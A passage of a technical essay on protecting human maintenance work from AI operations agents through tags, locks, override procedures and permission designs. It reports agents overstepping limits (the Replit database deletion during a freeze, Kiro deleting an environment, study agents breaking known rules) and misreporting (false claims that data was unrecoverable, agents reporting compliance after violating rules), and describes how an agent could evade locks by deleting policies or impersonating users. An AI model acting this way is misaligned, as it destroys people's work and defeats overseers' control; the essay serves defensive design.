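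Flux, Karpenter and Elastic's Kubernetes operator have similar flags. Like Argo CD, Flux applies configuration from Git. Karpenter adds and removes nodes to match demand, and Elastic's operator runs Elasticsearch on Kubernetes.

| Flag | Program that obeys it | What that program stops doing |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster API's `paused` annotation | Cluster API's controllers | Creating, scaling, repairing and deleting the cluster's machines |
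| Argo CD's `skip-reconcile` annotation | Argo CD | Updating that application |
| Flux's `suspend` setting | The Flux controller for that object | Applying changes from Git |
| Karpenter's `do-not-disrupt` annotation | Karpenter | Removing a node by choice, for example to save money |
| Elastic's `pause-orchestration` annotation (planned) | Elastic's operator | Applying configuration changes |

These flags are worth setting during the repair. If the engineer has turned off order-writing directly in the cluster, Argo CD's or Flux's flag keeps that tool from turning it back on. But the agent isn't one of these programs, and when it deletes the database pod, Kubernetes carries out the request without checking any of the flags. Anyone who can edit the flagged object can also remove the flag.

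A pause flag can still block a request by accident. Broadcom's *Workload Cluster stuck in Deleting state* describes a paused cluster that someone tried to delete. The deletion hung and left the virtual machines in place because it depended on the paused controllers to remove them. An agent with cloud credentials could have deleted the machines directly.

The flags are also easy to misread. Broadcom's *Reconciliation Paused Despite "Paused" Status Showing False* describes a cluster that did not scale although its pause field appeared to be false or empty. The controllers may treat the presence of the annotation as a pause, whatever its value. Kamaji's *Pausing Reconciliations* documents this as the intended behaviour for Kamaji's own flag. An agent that read "paused: false" would reasonably conclude that nobody had paused the cluster. Elastic's flag does not pause everything. According to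 Elastic's *Pause orchestration on ECK*, the operator continues to renew certificates and monitor health. An agent would have to learn what "paused" means in each project.

A tag can even backfire. CoreWeave uses its cordon-reason annotation only for output, though it looks like a place to explain a cordon. If a customer writes it by hand, the annotation won't cordon node-7 and could prompt the automation to uncordon it.

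### The node lifecycle conditions in Kubernetes 1.37

Kubernetes 1.37 introduced a standard place for maintenance notices. A condition is an entry in a node's status. It has a value of True, False or Unknown, a short machine-readable reason, and a message that people can read. Kubernetes' proposal for the change, KEP-5683, defines five new ones:

- `DrainInProgress`: someone is draining the node.
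- `Drained`: the drain has met the criteria that the person or program running it chose.
- `MaintenancePlanned`: the node is due for a change.
- `MaintenanceInProgress`: maintenance is happening now.
- `GracefulNodeShutdownInProgress`: the node is shutting down in an orderly way.

Maintenance here includes debugging, so the engineer could properly set `MaintenanceInProgress` to True on node-7 and explain the repair in the message.

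Nothing else in the cluster would change, because, according to the Kubernetes announcement, no core component reads the conditions yet. They come with a feature gate, a switch for an experimental feature, but the gate has practically no effect in this release. In the earlier cordon example, the agent uncordoned node-7 at 14:25 while the engineer was still working. With the new condition set, node-7 would have been marked as under maintenance but open to new pods, and the reporting job would still have landed on it.

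Any authorised actor may write the conditions. The proposal lists ownership and locking as non-goals, and Kubernetes' reference page leaves writers to coordinate by other means. A node has only one entry for each type of condition, with no field for its author. If the agent also sets `MaintenanceInProgress` for its security update, its reason and message replace the engineer's. When the agent finishes and sets the condition to False, the engineer's notice is gone.

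Writing a condition requires permission on the node's status, which is separate from the permission to cordon the node, so a team could let an agent cordon nodes without letting it edit maintenance notices. However, the proposal doesn't change the default roles, and a cluster administrator has both permissions.

The developers plan to make `kubectl drain` the first built-in writer. At first it will report only if the user sets an environment variable, and a failed report will produce a warning without affecting the drain. If the command crashes or its machine fails, `DrainInProgress` can stay True until an administrator corrects it. Under the proposal, a missing condition means "no observation was reported" and doesn't prove that nobody is draining the node.

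The conditions will matter more once programs act on them. In one of the proposal's use cases, fault-detection software recognises that an administrator is working on a node and doesn't report it as an unexpected failure, which is what the engineer wants from the agent. In another, an autoscaler that is shrinking the cluster chooses nodes under maintenance first. This is sensible for a node that someone is about to replace, but not for node-7, which has the half-repaired database on its local disk. Both use cases are ideas for later proposals, so a team should check which programs read the conditions before relying on them.

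CoreWeave warns that writing a condition with a JSON merge patch, a common way to update an object, replaces the node's whole list of conditions, including the one that reports whether the node is ready. CoreWeave's automation can then misjudge the node's state, and Kubernetes may terminate the pods running there, so an engineer who only meant to leave a note could shut down the database.

### Change tickets and maintenance windows

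Many companies record planned work in a ticketing system such as ServiceNow. A change request lists the affected system, the person assigned, the planned start and end, and the reason for the work. It contains most of what the agent needs to know, but the database has no reference to it that would help the agent find it.

Before restarting the database, the agent would have to find its record in ServiceNow, list the open change requests on that record, and check whether any are scheduled for the current time. It should then do the same for whatever the database depends on, such as node-7 and its network. Each step can fail. The cloud provider may call the database "orders-prod-1" while ServiceNow lists it as "Order management". The engineer may still be working after the planned end time. In an emergency, people often fix the fault before writing the ticket, so the agent may find no change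 request.

PagerDuty, which alerts on-call staff to faults, creates no new incidents for services covered by an active maintenance window. If the agent starts work in response to PagerDuty incidents, a window may protect the engineer better than any notice, because the agent never gets the task. But the window also hides real faults from people, and it ends on schedule. An agent that checks the database's health itself will still find that the database isn't accepting orders.

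A team can also have other software check for maintenance notices instead of relying on the agent. *ARBITER* (2026) describes a system for repairing Kubernetes applications in which the AI planners only propose changes. Only a separate, non-AI component can make them, and it first checks for a maintenance window and for anyone else intervening at the same time. The notice then locks out that one agent, as long as the agent has no other credentials and somebody has recorded the maintenance.

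### What a useful tag says

OSHA requires a tag to identify the employee who applied it and carry a legend such as "Do Not Start" or "Do Not Open". Its print and format must be standard within the facility. The tag must be where the lock would have been or, if that isn't possible, as close as is safe, in a position immediately obvious to anyone about to operate the device. Its fastening must be single-use and withstand at least 50 pounds of force. The employer or the worker must tell affected employees before the tag goes on and after it comes off.

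| What the reader needs | OSHA tag | Kubernetes lifecycle condition | ServiceNow change request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is working | Required | Only if the writer adds it to the message | The assigned person |
| What not to do | Required | Only if the writer adds it to the message | Only if the writer describes it |
| Why | A warning of the hazard | A reason and a message | A description |
| Until when | Not required | No field | The planned end |
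| How to reach the person | Not required | Only if the writer adds it to the message | Through the person's staff record |
| Where the notice is | On the device or close to it | On the node | In a separate system |

A factory worker can usually find the person named on a tag by walking over or asking around. An agent can't, so a tag for an agent also needs to include a way to reach the holder. An end time is useful too, but risky on its own. If the tag gives only "until 15:30", an agent that reads it at 15:31 will assume the database is free.

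For the repair, the engineer might write: "A. Visser is correcting order records by hand. The order failures are intentional. Do not restart, reconfigure or restore this database. The work should finish about 15:30, but this notice stands until I remove it. Call 4410 before changing anything." The second sentence may help most, because the agent has an alert about the failing orders.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes a standard format for notices to agents, similar to the robots.txt files that websites use to instruct web crawlers. A server shows the agent one fixed line that any program can recognise, followed by an explanation in plain English. The server can use the line to tell the agent to withdraw, slow down or take care. A later version adds an order to halt mid-task, with "change-freeze" as one of the standard reasons. Other fields give the scope, a contact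 and an expiry time. An agent that can't interpret the line should treat it as a refusal.

The proposal puts the notice at the point of access, which satisfies OSHA's rule about position better than a ticket does. It is still a tag, because the server sends the agent a request to leave but does not disconnect it.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent ignoring such a notice is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to stop making changes. On 18 July he posted on X that it had deleted the entire database during "a code freeze and shutdown".

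SaaStr later reported that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters and had already changed code during earlier freezes. It had direct access to the live data because the app's preview and production versions shared one database, which SaaStr admits it had not expected. SaaStr also concluded that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze, so it could only use warnings, which are tags rather than locks.

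The agent then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr got its records back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. When asked to explain itself, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked". Many headlines repeated this, but a language model's account of itself is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

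Replit did not dispute the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged Lemkin's posts on 20 July and promised to separate development and production databases automatically. According to TechTarget, he said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Replit also announced a mode for planning without changing code, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

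Separating the databases was the most useful of these measures because it doesn't require the agent to obey anything. OSHA made a similar choice when it required machines installed or overhauled after 2 January 1990 to be able to accept a lock, so that employers would have less need for tags.

### How often agents break stated limits

One incident can't show how often agents disregard a notice. Several studies from 2026 have measured something close to it.

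Stating a limit does help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which an agent did something outside the permitted scope, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords. In 76 scenarios, they compared prompts that differed only in whether they stated the scope. Claude Code, tested with three models, overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs when the prompt stated the scope and in 15.8% to 21.1% when it didn't.

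Those scenarios came from a small, hand-picked set. In a set of 500 that also varied other features of the tasks, the difference for one model fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The program around the model had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which pauses for confirmation.

The notice also has to be precise. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 kinds of operations task, including releasing a stale workspace lock. It varied how clearly the request identified the action and its target, and whether a mistake would affect production. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Many of the requests were deliberately vague, so these figures don't measure disobedience. Cues that a mistake would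 be far-reaching barely reduced the agents' willingness to act, while unclear targets led to many more errors. A tag reading "production, be careful" would therefore probably achieve little, and the tag should instead name the database and the forbidden actions.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the engineer's situation. It uses seven fictional organisations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools, including a ticket tracker. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary assignment that it could finish only by breaking a rule, such as one protecting another team's running job. The user sometimes stated the rule in the request. In other scenarios, the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to, and the tools showed which items it covered. The researchers ran every task with and without persistence, meaning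 instructions to finish the job plus up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early.

Twelve open models completed 13,968 runs in all. Code checked whether the protected item had changed. The average rates of violation were:

| Where the rule was | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

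With persistence, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen in 98.3% of the violations of document rules. In a sample of those violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning 89% of the time before breaking it. In the wider sample, agents most often justified violations by citing the user's goal. Some agents then hid what they had done. In 12 of its 20 sampled violations, Gemma 4 26B reported that it had complied.

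A maintenance notice is much more like the internal document than like the user's request, because the agent comes across it while working on something else and it conflicts with the task. The shop's agent also has a standing instruction to keep services healthy, and every new alert about missing orders could act as another reminder to finish the job.

Results varied widely between models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%, so a team would learn more from testing its own agent than from the average. The tasks were also unusually hard on the agents because every approver was away and the agents couldn't message anyone. The only acceptable result was to stop with the work unfinished. An agent that could call the engineer might do better. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

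Proprietary models overstep as well, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Qu and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues also cite OpenAI's August 2026 report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In that incident, agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up on a task and turned increasingly to out-of-bounds methods when they couldn't solve it.

A notice may also lose its effect over a long session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 4,416 trials with simulated tools, agents stopped following prohibitions as a conversation grew but kept following instructions to do something. If that holds for operations work, "call 4410 before changing anything" should stay effective longer than "do not restart", and the engineer should include both.

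### Why tags are still worth using

A tag takes a minute to write and needs no special permissions or new software. Most of the collisions in the running example are honest mistakes. The agent restarts the database because the database appears to have failed, or uncordons node-7 because the agent has finished its own update. An agent that reads on the tag what the engineer is doing has no reason to do either.

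Tags also make locks work better. An unexplained refusal looks like a fault, and an agent whose job is to clear faults will look for a way round it. If the refusal includes a name, a reason and a phone number, the agent can try contacting that person instead.

Lee and colleagues found that the same rule was far more effective in the user's request than in a document, which suggests that whoever runs the agent should mention the repair in its instructions before the work starts, as well as leaving a note on the database. Even with the rule in the request, the agents broke about one rule in 20 without persistence and one in 12 with it. These rates apply when the rule and the task conflict, as they do when a database isn't taking orders. A team might accept that risk for a small job with a fresh backup, but the order tables should have a lock as well as the tag.

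The engineer also has to remove the tag and tell people that the work is over, as OSHA requires. If a cluster were full of old "do not touch" notices, colleagues and agents would learn that they usually mean nothing.

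## Overrides: forced unlocks, administrator bypass and emergency access

People learn to ignore tags when old ones are left in place, but a forgotten lock stops work. Suppose the engineer locks the order database, then falls ill and leaves for hospital with the tables half corrected. The shop can't take orders until somebody else gets past the lock and finishes the repair. Programs that crash partway through a job, such as Terraform runs, cause the same problem more often.

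Teams need an override for stale locks like these. Without one, people would avoid the lock or switch it off, as one user on HashiCorp's forum did when leftover locks kept blocking a pipeline. But the agent could also use any override to remove the engineer's lock, so the lock's protection depends on who may use the override and what they have to do first.

### OSHA's exception for an absent worker

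Under the machine rule, the worker who applied a lock removes it. OSHA allows one exception, for a worker who isn't available. The employer may then direct someone else to remove the lock, but only under a specific written procedure that is already part of its safety programme and that it has trained people to follow. The procedure must include at least these steps:

1. The employer verifies that the worker who applied the lock is not at the facility.
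2. The employer makes all reasonable efforts to contact the worker and report the removal.
3. The employer makes sure the worker knows about it before resuming work there.

The employer may remove the lock without the worker's agreement, even if nobody answers the phone. The last step protects someone who locked a machine on Monday evening and would otherwise reach into it on Tuesday morning, believing it was still off. The employer must also show that the procedure is as safe as removal by the worker. As with any release, someone has to inspect the machine, clear people from the area and tell affected employees before it starts.

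OSHA once said that employers had to destroy the lock, for example with bolt cutters, and could not use a master key. It withdrew that advice in February 2000 and now accepts a master key if the employer follows the steps above and lets only authorised, trained people get the key. OSHA reasoned that safety depends on procedures, training and accountability, whichever tool removes the lock. A few months later, OSHA (2000) agreed to a plan for prisons in which only a trained management representative could use the master key. The prisons also had to check periodically whether the policy was working.

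The exception does not allow removing a lock for convenience. In a 2006 letter, OSHA refused to let a shift supervisor cut off a lock, or open it with a master key, to test equipment during a group job. The supervisor had to wait until everyone had taken their personal locks off the lockbox that held the key.

The first step is the hardest for the database, because the engineer may be working from home, while a factory can check whether a worker has left the building. A closed connection doesn't prove that the engineer has stopped, since they could be reading a log or restarting a laptop. A colleague would have to look for open sessions and running scripts, then phone the engineer. The last step is easier, because the team could suspend the engineer's database login until the engineer confirms that the lock is gone. Someone also has to inspect how far the repair got, because clearing the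 lock alone would let new orders into half-corrected tables.

### What the tools ask for

The table compares overrides from the earlier sections with OSHA's exception. "No" means the override's documentation describes no such step, although a team could add one.

| Override | Checks that the holder is gone | Tries to contact the holder | Needs a second person | Records a reason | Makes sure the holder knows afterwards |
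|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's exception | Yes | Yes | Yes, the employer directs it | Not required | Yes |
| Terraform `force-unlock` | No | No | No | No | No |
| HCP Terraform force-unlock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kubernetes uncordon | No | No | No | No | No |
| Switching off MySQL `read_only` | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ending SQL Server's single-user mode | Partly, because it refuses while the holder is connected | No | No | No | No |
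| Editing a GitHub ruleset | No | No | No | No | No |
| Editing an Argo CD sync window | No | No | No | No | No |
| Overriding an Octopus Deploy freeze | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AWS Change Manager, during a closed period | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

SQL Server comes closest to checking on the lock holder, but it checks only for a connection, which the engineer loses in a restart. Octopus and AWS require a reason for a change, and AWS also requires an approver, but neither checks whether anyone is still working. With most of these tools, the engineer might not learn that the lock was gone until a correction conflicted with a new order.

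A padlock doesn't check any of this either, so the employer has to. A team could follow the same procedure for `force-unlock`, and by OSHA's reasoning it would then matter little which tool removed the lock. Controlling access to the key is harder, because OSHA wants few people to have access to a master key, and an agent with administrator credentials has the equivalent of one on every task.

### The Ministry of Justice's two procedures

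The UK's Ministry of Justice has published two runbooks for clearing Terraform locks. In the older one, engineers delete the lock from DynamoDB with a script or by hand. The script takes only the name of a namespace, a division of the ministry's cluster, and deletes whatever lock record it finds there. It doesn't check the lock's ID, so it could delete a newer lock than the one the engineer meant to clear.

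The script also deletes a second record, which holds a checksum that Terraform uses to detect an outdated copy of the state. According to the runbook, Terraform will recreate any missing records. The example namespace ends in "prod", so the procedure is apparently not just for test systems. The page was due for review in December 2025 and carries a warning that it might be out of date.

The newer runbook, from June 2026, covers development clusters, where a leftover lock can prevent engineers from deleting a cluster they no longer need. The Ministry of Justice gives them a prepared job called Force Unlock Terraform State, which takes the cluster's name, the lock's ID and the location of the Terraform configuration. Requiring the ID is an improvement because the job can then avoid removing a newer lock. The job also has a single purpose, which avoids the risk of someone deleting the wrong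 record by hand in the DynamoDB console.

The newer instructions still have no step for confirming that the earlier run has ended, and they don't mention an approver or a reason. The job may run checks that the page doesn't describe. In the page's example, the lock holder is a temporary build machine, so there would be no person to contact.

This is reasonable for a development cluster that someone is about to delete, but it would be a poor model for production. An agent that applied either runbook to the order database's infrastructure would have no instruction to look for the engineer first.

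### Break-glass access

Break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind glass, lets someone bypass normal controls in an emergency. Google and AWS describe much stricter conditions for it than most tools place on a forced unlock.

Google (2024) describes a system in which engineers are not permanent members of the roles that run production services. An engineer who needs a role requests temporary membership, gives a business justification and waits for another authorised person to approve the request. Access typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification must refer to an ongoing production emergency. Google later audits each grant of its most sensitive roles, partly to find out which ordinary tool would have made the grant unnecessary.

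Google makes one exception, for when its own staff are locked out of its systems. One person may then log in to a machine without approval, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google keeps a full transcript of the session.

AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends that customers keep a separate account that nobody uses in normal operations. A colleague or manager should approve each request, and deputies should cover when the first approver is away. The security team should get an alert if someone uses the account outside an incident the company is already tracking. AWS's *Break glass access* adds that one trusted person often has the password and another has the hardware security key, so signing in typically takes two people. It also recommends at least two emergency users in case one isn't available.

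AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* suggests putting "BREAK-GLASS" in the names of emergency accounts so that they are easy to find in the logs. Microsoft recommends sending an alert whenever such an account is used and testing the accounts at least every 90 days. After each use, reviewers should decide whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse.

Slides from a conference talk on Google's approach (USENIX, 2019) describe rules requiring every production change to come from automation, pass a software check first or use audited break-glass access. The speakers estimated that these rules could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered. They extrapolated this figure from a sample of their own incident reviews. It covers the whole approach, so the share due to break-glass controls is unknown.

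People may start using emergency access routinely if it is easier than the normal tools. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, suggests that teams review the past week's uses of emergency access at a weekly meeting, because colleagues know the work well enough to notice an odd request. If the same task keeps needing emergency access, the team probably needs a safer tool for it. By the same logic, a team that forces a Terraform lock open every week should find out why its jobs keep crashing.

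Barrett and colleagues also caution that reviewers can learn little about what someone did as an administrator from a log entry showing that they opened a session. An override that releases one named lock is much easier to review, so in this respect the ministry's prepared job is a better design than an emergency login.

Break-glass procedures check whether the person asking has a good reason, but the published steps don't require anyone to find out who might be working under a lock. "The shop can't take orders" is a real emergency, and a careful approver could accept it at 2:20 pm without knowing about the repair. To prevent this, the team would have to add OSHA's steps and have the approver call the engineer before granting access.

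### When an agent is asking

An agent told to restore service may treat a lock on the database as part of the fault, while a human colleague would probably wonder who locked it.

Anthropic has an internal log of incidents in which its agents went further than the user had asked, including one that began with a request to clean up old branches. A classifier screens its coding agent's actions. The company tuned it mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and clearing the engineer's lock to get the shop running could be either one.

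An agent can retry with almost no effort, which undermines rules of thumb that work for people. The ministry's older runbook treats repeated failures as a sign that a lock is stale. If a job runs once an hour, three failures in a row mean the lock has been there for at least two hours. An agent that retries every ten seconds will fail three times in 20 seconds, which shows almost nothing about the holder.

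An agent can also keep asking for approval, and people may often approve dangerous requests. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese trade-press article, reports an experiment by Anthropic with 1,053 testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked the command in 937 of 1,053 cases, or 89%.

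Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it made the classifier the default on several of its plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). An approver would probably also pay more attention to a monthly unlock request than to the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon. But if an agent asks about every leftover lock, the approver could soon start approving those requests without much thought too. Barrett and colleagues make the related point that approvals between people have little value unless the approver feels able to refuse.

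The agent may also be unable to tell whether a lock is stale or its holder is just slow, because the lock's start time doesn't show whether anyone is still working. Scalr, which sells a service for running Terraform, advises people to ask their team before forcing a lock open. A lock held by a person is especially easy to misjudge, because an engineer may study a table for 20 minutes without sending a command.

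Past success can make this worse. Suppose 19 out of 20 old locks in the shop's systems come from crashed jobs. An agent that clears every old lock will be right 95% of the time, and the team will come to trust it, even though the remaining lock could be the engineer's.

A blocked agent has better options than forcing the lock. Scalr recommends telling Terraform to wait for a lock for a set time, which is enough for most slow runs. If the lock is still held after that, the agent could ask a person. Barrett and colleagues describe refusals that come with a token, which the caller can use to request temporary access or pass to a support team. The on-call engineer could use the token to look up what the agent had tried to do and why the system had refused.

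### Whether an agent should have override rights

A limited search found no published work that argues directly for or against letting agents override locks. Related work supports two positions.

The stricter view is that an agent should never have the right. OSHA's exception depends on an employer who takes responsibility for the removal and can reach the absent worker. An agent can make the phone call, but it can't take responsibility if the answer is wrong. Outside the lockout exception, Google doesn't let its own engineers enter its most critical services alone, even in an emergency, so it would be odd to trust an agent with more.

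The closest experimental evidence comes from *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), a benchmark by PostgresAI, which sells PostgreSQL tools. AI models acting alone broke live PostgreSQL clusters 13 times. The company then split the work between two AI roles and a conventional, predictable program. One AI role investigated, drafted a change and rehearsed it on a copy of the database. The other reviewed the request and could reject it. Neither could write to production, and only the program could make the approved change.

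This arrangement blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. This was a vendor's test of its own design, and it wasn't about locks. But the result suggests that an agent can remain useful without the power to act on its own judgment, and that a second AI reviewer will still miss some harmful changes.

People need a way past the locks because the agent itself may have failed. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends manual procedures for that situation, stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent's systems. It also recommends clear triggers, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that staff don't lose time debating whether to take over.

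Under the strict position, whenever one of the agent's own jobs crashes at night and leaves a lock behind, someone has to get up to deal with it or the work waits until morning. Aircall built an unlock tool for its assistant because of roughly this problem. Frequent requests would also make the approver less attentive, including to the locks that protect people's work.

The other position would let an agent clear a lock only if the agent placed it and can prove that it is stale. This resembles HashiCorp's advice to use force-unlock only on your own lock, after automatic unlocking has failed. The proof should consist of facts that a program can check:

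- The lock's ID matches the one the agent saved when it started the run.
- The platform that carried out the run reports that it has ended.
- Enough time has passed for any delayed requests to arrive.

The age of the lock wouldn't count as proof, and neither would a belief that the holder is probably away.

"Its own lock" has to mean the lock from that particular run, because two copies of an agent may share an account.

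Under both positions, the agent may not release the engineer's lock, however old it looks. They differ only on whether the agent may release locks left by its own crashed jobs. Allowing that seems sensible if the system can refuse every other unlock. Terraform's usual S3 setup can't do this, so until the team changes the permissions, either position relies on the agent following instructions.

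## Making a lock that the agent cannot release

Changing those permissions doesn't require a special product. Cloud providers, Kubernetes and databases already have access controls that can refuse the agent while a person is working, as long as the team meets four conditions:

1. The agent has its own identity, so a system can refuse the agent and still serve the engineer.
2. The refusal is at the isolation point, where the system checks every request, whichever tool sent it.
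3. The agent cannot edit the rule that refuses it.
4. None of the agent's credentials can release the lock, either directly or by letting it act as the engineer.

An agent with full administrator credentials fails the third condition almost everywhere, so before the repair the shop would have to take away its agent's permission to change permissions. The agent could keep permission to restart, resize and reconfigure most systems. AWS advises teams to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, and to grant permissions according to how much damage they would accept.

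### The Kiro disruption at AWS

A disruption at AWS in December 2025 shows why the first condition matters. Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported on the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

| | The Financial Times's account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A user error interrupted one service |
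| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used | An "extremely limited" event affecting AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region |
| Cause | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers running them, and nobody else had to approve the changes | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or manual action |
| Second incident | Another Amazon AI tool contributed to a second outage | No second event affected AWS |

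The Financial Times's account in the table comes from The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts differ on whether the AI was to blame, but largely agree about the permissions. AWS told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address the reported decision to delete the environment.

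Amazon is right that a person or a script could have done the same damage with that role. But AWS warns in its own security guidance that developers often have broad permissions because people use judgment, and that an agent inherits the permissions without the judgment. If Kiro had used a separate role without permission to delete the environment, AWS would have refused the deletion, however broad the engineer's permissions were.

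Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In March, Fortune reported that internal Amazon documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

### Design 1: deny the agent's role in the cloud

The first design uses AWS permissions to protect both the Terraform state and the database server. According to AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission, whether the denial is in a policy on the role or on the resource. The engineer can therefore add a denial for the repair and remove it afterwards, without working through everything the agent's role allows.

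The first denial covers the state file and the lock record, which the agent's role should be able to read during the repair but not write or delete.

If the agent were denied only permission to delete the lock record, it could still replace the engineer's lock with an ordinary upload, because S3 rejects a duplicate record only when the upload request specifies that it should. Each run would also leave a stale lock behind if the agent could create a lock record but not delete it.

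A denial on the state alone would be dangerous, because the agent could run Terraform with locking switched off, change the database server and then fail to save a record of the change. The second denial therefore has to stop the agent's role from restarting, changing or deleting the server, its disk and its network rules.

The team must also put the denials where the agent cannot change them. AWS describes two suitable kinds of policy. The security team can attach a permission boundary to a role to limit what the role can ever do. A service control policy, which a central team manages, limits a whole account or group of accounts. HashiCorp also suggests keeping the state in a separate administrative account, which would prevent an agent that administers only the production account from changing the storage policy.

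An engineer usually can't edit policies at that level in a hurry. The team could instead write a permanent rule that denies the agent's role any change to a resource with the tag `repair-holder`, including a change to its tags. The engineer would then lock the server by adding the tag with a username as its value, and unlock it by removing the tag. Some AWS actions don't support conditions on resource tags, so the team should test the rule on the actions that matter. A colleague could also remove the tag, so it locks out the agent but isn't quite a personal lock.

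When an agent and an engineer share an AWS role, a policy can deny requests that come through AWS's own MCP servers while allowing the engineer's direct ones. The servers mark every request they pass on, and the caller can't forge or remove the mark. However, AWS warns that an agent with a command line can call AWS directly, and the policy won't deny those requests because they have no mark. Giving the agent a separate role and putting the denial on that role covers both paths.

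This design doesn't cover logins to the database itself or changes that the deployment pipeline makes under its own role. To block the pipeline's changes, the engineer would have to lock the pipeline too or write the denial to cover every role except their own.

### Design 2: a Kubernetes policy that checks the holder

A team can use an admission policy to assign a cordon to a holder and check requests to release it. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a rule in such a policy can examine the current object, the object as the request would change it, and the requester's username, which the API server establishes through its own authentication.

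The engineer would cordon node-7 and add an annotation, `example.com/holder`, containing the engineer's username. A permanent rule would then refuse any update or deletion of the node unless this is true:

`oldObject.metadata.annotations['example.com/holder'] == request.userInfo.username`

The rule has to read the holder from the old version of the node. If it read the new version, the agent could put its own name in the annotation and uncordon the node in the same request. A second rule should require anyone adding the annotation to use their own username.

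Several details decide whether this works:

- The rule must first check that the annotation exists. Otherwise the expression produces an error on every unlocked node, and by default Kubernetes refuses a request when a rule produces an error.
- The policy must cover updates to a node's status as well as to the node, because a status update can also change annotations.
- Kubelets constantly report their nodes' status, so the policy has to exempt them. Kubernetes gives an example of this exemption. The built-in controller that adds the cordon's taint needs one too.
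- A separate object, called a binding, puts the policy into effect, and its action must be "Deny". With "Warn" or "Audit", Kubernetes reports the problem but makes the change.

The refusal can include a message built from the node's data, such as "A. Visser is repairing this node, call 4410". The agent would then receive the tag when the lock stopped it.

A cluster administrator can normally delete an admission policy, so an agent with that role could delete the policy before doing what it forbids. To prevent this, Kubernetes (2026) added an option in version 1.36 for the API server to load policies from files on its own disk. Nobody can change or remove those policies through the API. One published example uses such a file to protect other policies that have a "protected" label. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the feature was experimental and off by default in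 that version.

Policies on disk can't use settings stored elsewhere in the cluster, as Kubernetes' *KEP-5793* explains, and the team has to copy the files to each API server itself. The holder rule doesn't need such settings, because the node records the holder. But many companies rent clusters from a cloud provider that doesn't give customers access to the API server's disk, so they would have to take away the agent's permission to edit admission policies instead.

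They would also have to remove the agent's permission to impersonate other users. Kubernetes lets administrators with this permission send requests under another user's name, so the agent could use the engineer's username and the rule would allow the change.

The design protects only the node's record in Kubernetes. The agent could still log in to the machine or the database, and it could delete the database pod unless a similar rule covers pods.

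### Design 3: suspend the agent's logins

The simplest design removes the agent's access during the repair. The engineer, or a colleague with the necessary rights, disables the agent's database login, closes its open sessions and suspends its token for the hosting provider's API.

Closing the agent's sessions is essential because disabling a PostgreSQL login, like restricting an Oracle database, leaves existing connections open. An agent still connected as a superuser could re-enable its own login. Once its sessions are closed, the agent cannot use even a superuser account unless it has another way in.

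Suspending the hosting token blocks the route that the agent at PocketOS used. Some providers only let customers revoke a token permanently, so someone has to issue a new one after the repair. If the agent uses temporary credentials, stopping it from getting new ones leaves the current ones working until they expire. AWS role credentials can last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, according to HashiCorp's documentation. On AWS, a denial on the role is better because AWS checks it on each request.

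This design is easy to explain and needs no policy language, but it blocks more than it needs to. A PostgreSQL login covers every database on the server, so the agent would also lose access to databases that nobody is repairing. It couldn't read the order tables either, so it might report a second outage.

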